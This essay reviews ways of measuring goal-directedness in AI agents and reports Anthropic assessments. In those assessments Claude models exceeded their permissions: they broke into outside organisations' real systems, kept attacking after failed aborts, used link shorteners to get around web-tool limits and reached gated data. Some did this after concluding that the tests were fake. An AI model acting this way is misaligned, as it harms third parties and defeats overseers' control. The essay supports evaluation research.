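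Suppose a mouse can tell whether a piece of cheese is on its left or its right, each equally likely, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. The clockwork toy that always turns right also scores 0 here, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its turns. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, because missing it that often is as unlikely to be an accident as reaching it that often. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

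A system's score depends on the situations in which the observer measures it. Suppose the invoice firm counts each correct decision about whether to send a reminder, and 31 of its 40 customers still owe money. The timed job that emails everyone is right 77.5% of the time and scores 0.16 per invoice. An agent that checks the ledger and decides correctly 80% of the time scores only slightly more, at 0.19. If only half the customers owed money, the timed job would score 0 and the agent would still score 0.19.

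The choice of utility function matters even more. If the observer gives a point for each email sent, the timed job gets the maximum score. The one-line function that always requests the same ledger entry also gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to request that entry. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take a set of utility functions specified by the observer and choose the one that best predicts the behaviour. That set needs to exclude goals made to fit the behaviour, or a stuck loop will look perfectly goal-directed.

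MEG also adds up over a run. Forty decisions at 80% accuracy score 7.7 in total, 11 times as much as one perfect choice. An orchestrator can therefore raise the total just by making more calls to the same model, so comparing runs of different lengths requires a score per decision.

### Performance compared with ability

An agent with little skill scores low on MEG even if it does its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

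GD = (*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the average result of random actions, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the best average result that a system with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks take place in a text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%, so taking several readings gives a better estimate. With five blocks to choose from, on average two picked at random make a 15 cm tower and the two tallest make a 17.5 cm tower. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but its towers average only 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over random choice when it could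 have gained 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

To estimate ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. For the tower, they asked the model only for the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks a builder with those errors would choose. A second task was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that each action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage would appear. The fourth combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

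Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but no model clearly made full use of its abilities on the first and fourth tasks. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, took one reading per block, wrote that it should probably take more, and continued without doing so. GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

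The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

These results apply to models of that time. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, but current agents mostly use reasoning models. A model can also score low for reasons other than weak pursuit of the goal, such as training to keep answers short. The researchers usually excluded runs that had not finished after about 100 steps, so we can learn little from the scores about runs that get stuck.

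Everitt and colleagues also tried using the number of measurements a model took as a sign of persistence. Weaker models sometimes kept requesting the same measurement, which inflated the count. They acknowledge that one can't tell habit from deliberate effort by the count alone.

### The grid-world study

When an agent goes the wrong way, its performance alone can't show whether it has lost track of its goal or misjudged where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by looking inside the model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from empty rooms to mazes, with ten runs on each.

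The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as preferring to go right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first.

With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually mean progress, and that this competed with the goal in the prompt. A full score for pursuing the prompt's goal would therefore miss part of what drives the model.

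They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so some errors may come from an imprecise internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the share of such moves was highest, at 88%, on fairly open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good, so some matches probably occurred by chance.

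The probes also recovered part of a plan. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned and 42% of the time before, compared with 25% for random guessing. Probes correctly predicted the first five moves in order at most 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs the move. Replacing activity where the model reads the grid is close to changing the prompt. The moves did not change when they replaced activity in single layers at the points where the probes had read the map, so the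 evidence that this map guides the moves is weak. The study also covers only one model and one kind of task.

### Is there an objective fact to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections concern outcomes that a system can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about, and both have a MEG of 0. That is reasonable for a measure of behaviour, but a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of opportunity. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure could in theory avoid such problems because it accounts for ability. However, when no action can change the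 result, *R*, *R*₀ and *R*ₘₐₓ are all equal, so the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

A harder problem is how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food. At the invoice firm, "remind everyone who owes money" and "draft a reminder for every invoice the ledger lists as unpaid" predict the same behaviour until a customer pays two invoices with one transfer. A researcher can test that case, but other descriptions will still fit equally well. This is a serious problem for MEG when the goal is unknown. It matters less for Everitt and colleagues, who measure only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Their score therefore can't detect any other goal.

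MEG also treats the system as the only agent in its environment. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. The same problem arises for the agents in Vending-Bench, which bargain with suppliers. Researchers could still compare an agent's profit with its abilities, but the score would depend on which suppliers it faced.

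Another objection to probes is that the same goal can take many internal forms. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) trained a classifier to detect from a model's activity whether its training had scored every token or only a few, and treated models scored on only a few as more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given their weights could not tell which task each had learned. This is only weak evidence against Xu and Rivera or the grid-world study, because both used activity rather than weights. A better reason to doubt Xu and Rivera's measure is that scoring fewer tokens may have little to do with having a goal.

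These objections show that a score is incomplete without the utility function and the range of situations behind it. The score can still be useful, just as a car's speed is useful even though it depends on what one measures it against. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, and they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations.

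### Separating the loop from the model

None of these scores separates the model's contribution from the orchestrator's. Suppose an orchestrator accepts a tower only after the model has measured every block five times. The towers get better, and the score from Everitt and colleagues' formula rises, even though the model hasn't changed.

An experiment can separate the effects of the model and the loop by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose two models score 0.60 and 0.90 in an ordinary loop, and 0.85 and 0.92 in the loop that requires five measurements. Changing the model adds 0.30 in the first loop but only 0.07 in the second. Because the model's effect depends on the loop, there is no general figure for the share of the behaviour that comes from the model.

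The trials by Schabert and Peters had this design, but they measured compliance and accuracy rather than goal-directedness. The most relevant experiments come from an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence that the systems were real in whatever way let them continue.

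To compare models, the researchers gave nine of them the same transcripts, each cut off just before a harmful action. The table shows roughly how often three of the nine did not take that action on the next turn.

| Model | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% | 20–41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
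| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Because the transcript was fixed, the differences within each column come from the models. But Opus 5 always held back in one case and almost never in another, so a single number for its recklessness would be misleading. The replays also covered only one turn, and the models were usually continuing actions that another model had chosen.

Anthropic therefore also ran the models from the start in a simulated test whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. All three models took such actions only when they had concluded, correctly in these tests, that at least part of the situation was fake.

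Other experiments kept the model fixed. An internal research model had attacked unrelated systems after its assigned target shut down. The researchers replayed the run with a command for ending an impossible task and a promise of no penalty for using it. In all of these replays, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays that started from a later point, where the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

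In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of an error in the orchestrator. The model tried seven more times, attacked other systems between attempts, and stopped only when it ran out of tokens. A working abort command might have prevented the harm, but the failure doesn't explain why the model went on to break into someone else's machine.

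The transcript also had a large effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when its input ended with a reminder to stay within the task's scope, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. This suggests that reasoning models' earlier actions can lead them to continue a course of action, even though Sinha and colleagues found that such models were not led into repeating arithmetic mistakes.

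Models also respond differently when the orchestrator blocks an action. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after being blocked, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from a simulated attack on another company's service. None of eight ordinary Claude models, including Opus 4.8, carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward exploiting grading flaws carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This result doesn't explain the original incidents, since Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training.

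### Working around restrictions

Two reports from October 2026 describe similar behaviour outside those four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and their effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

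The loop contributed by calling the model again after the web tool refused a request. But it would also have accepted a response saying that the page was unreachable, and the run could have ended there. The model's output instead contained another route to the page, which suggests a tendency, learned in training, to finish the task, even if the loop gave that tendency a chance to take effect.

The other report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Most runs did not include such actions, so neither the loop nor the model's training made them inevitable.

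Anthropic's September assessment found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond the assigned task. This exposes a gap in both formal measures, because if the utility function rewards only finishing the task, a model that breaks the rules to finish it can score higher than one that stops and reports the problem. Everitt and colleagues accept that full goal-directedness is not always desirable, giving the example that it is good to make money but not by fraud.

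A developer should therefore measure restraint separately. One way is to give the agent a task it can't complete within its permissions and count how often it reports this instead of looking for a way around them. Anthropic has added a test like this to its pre-release checks.
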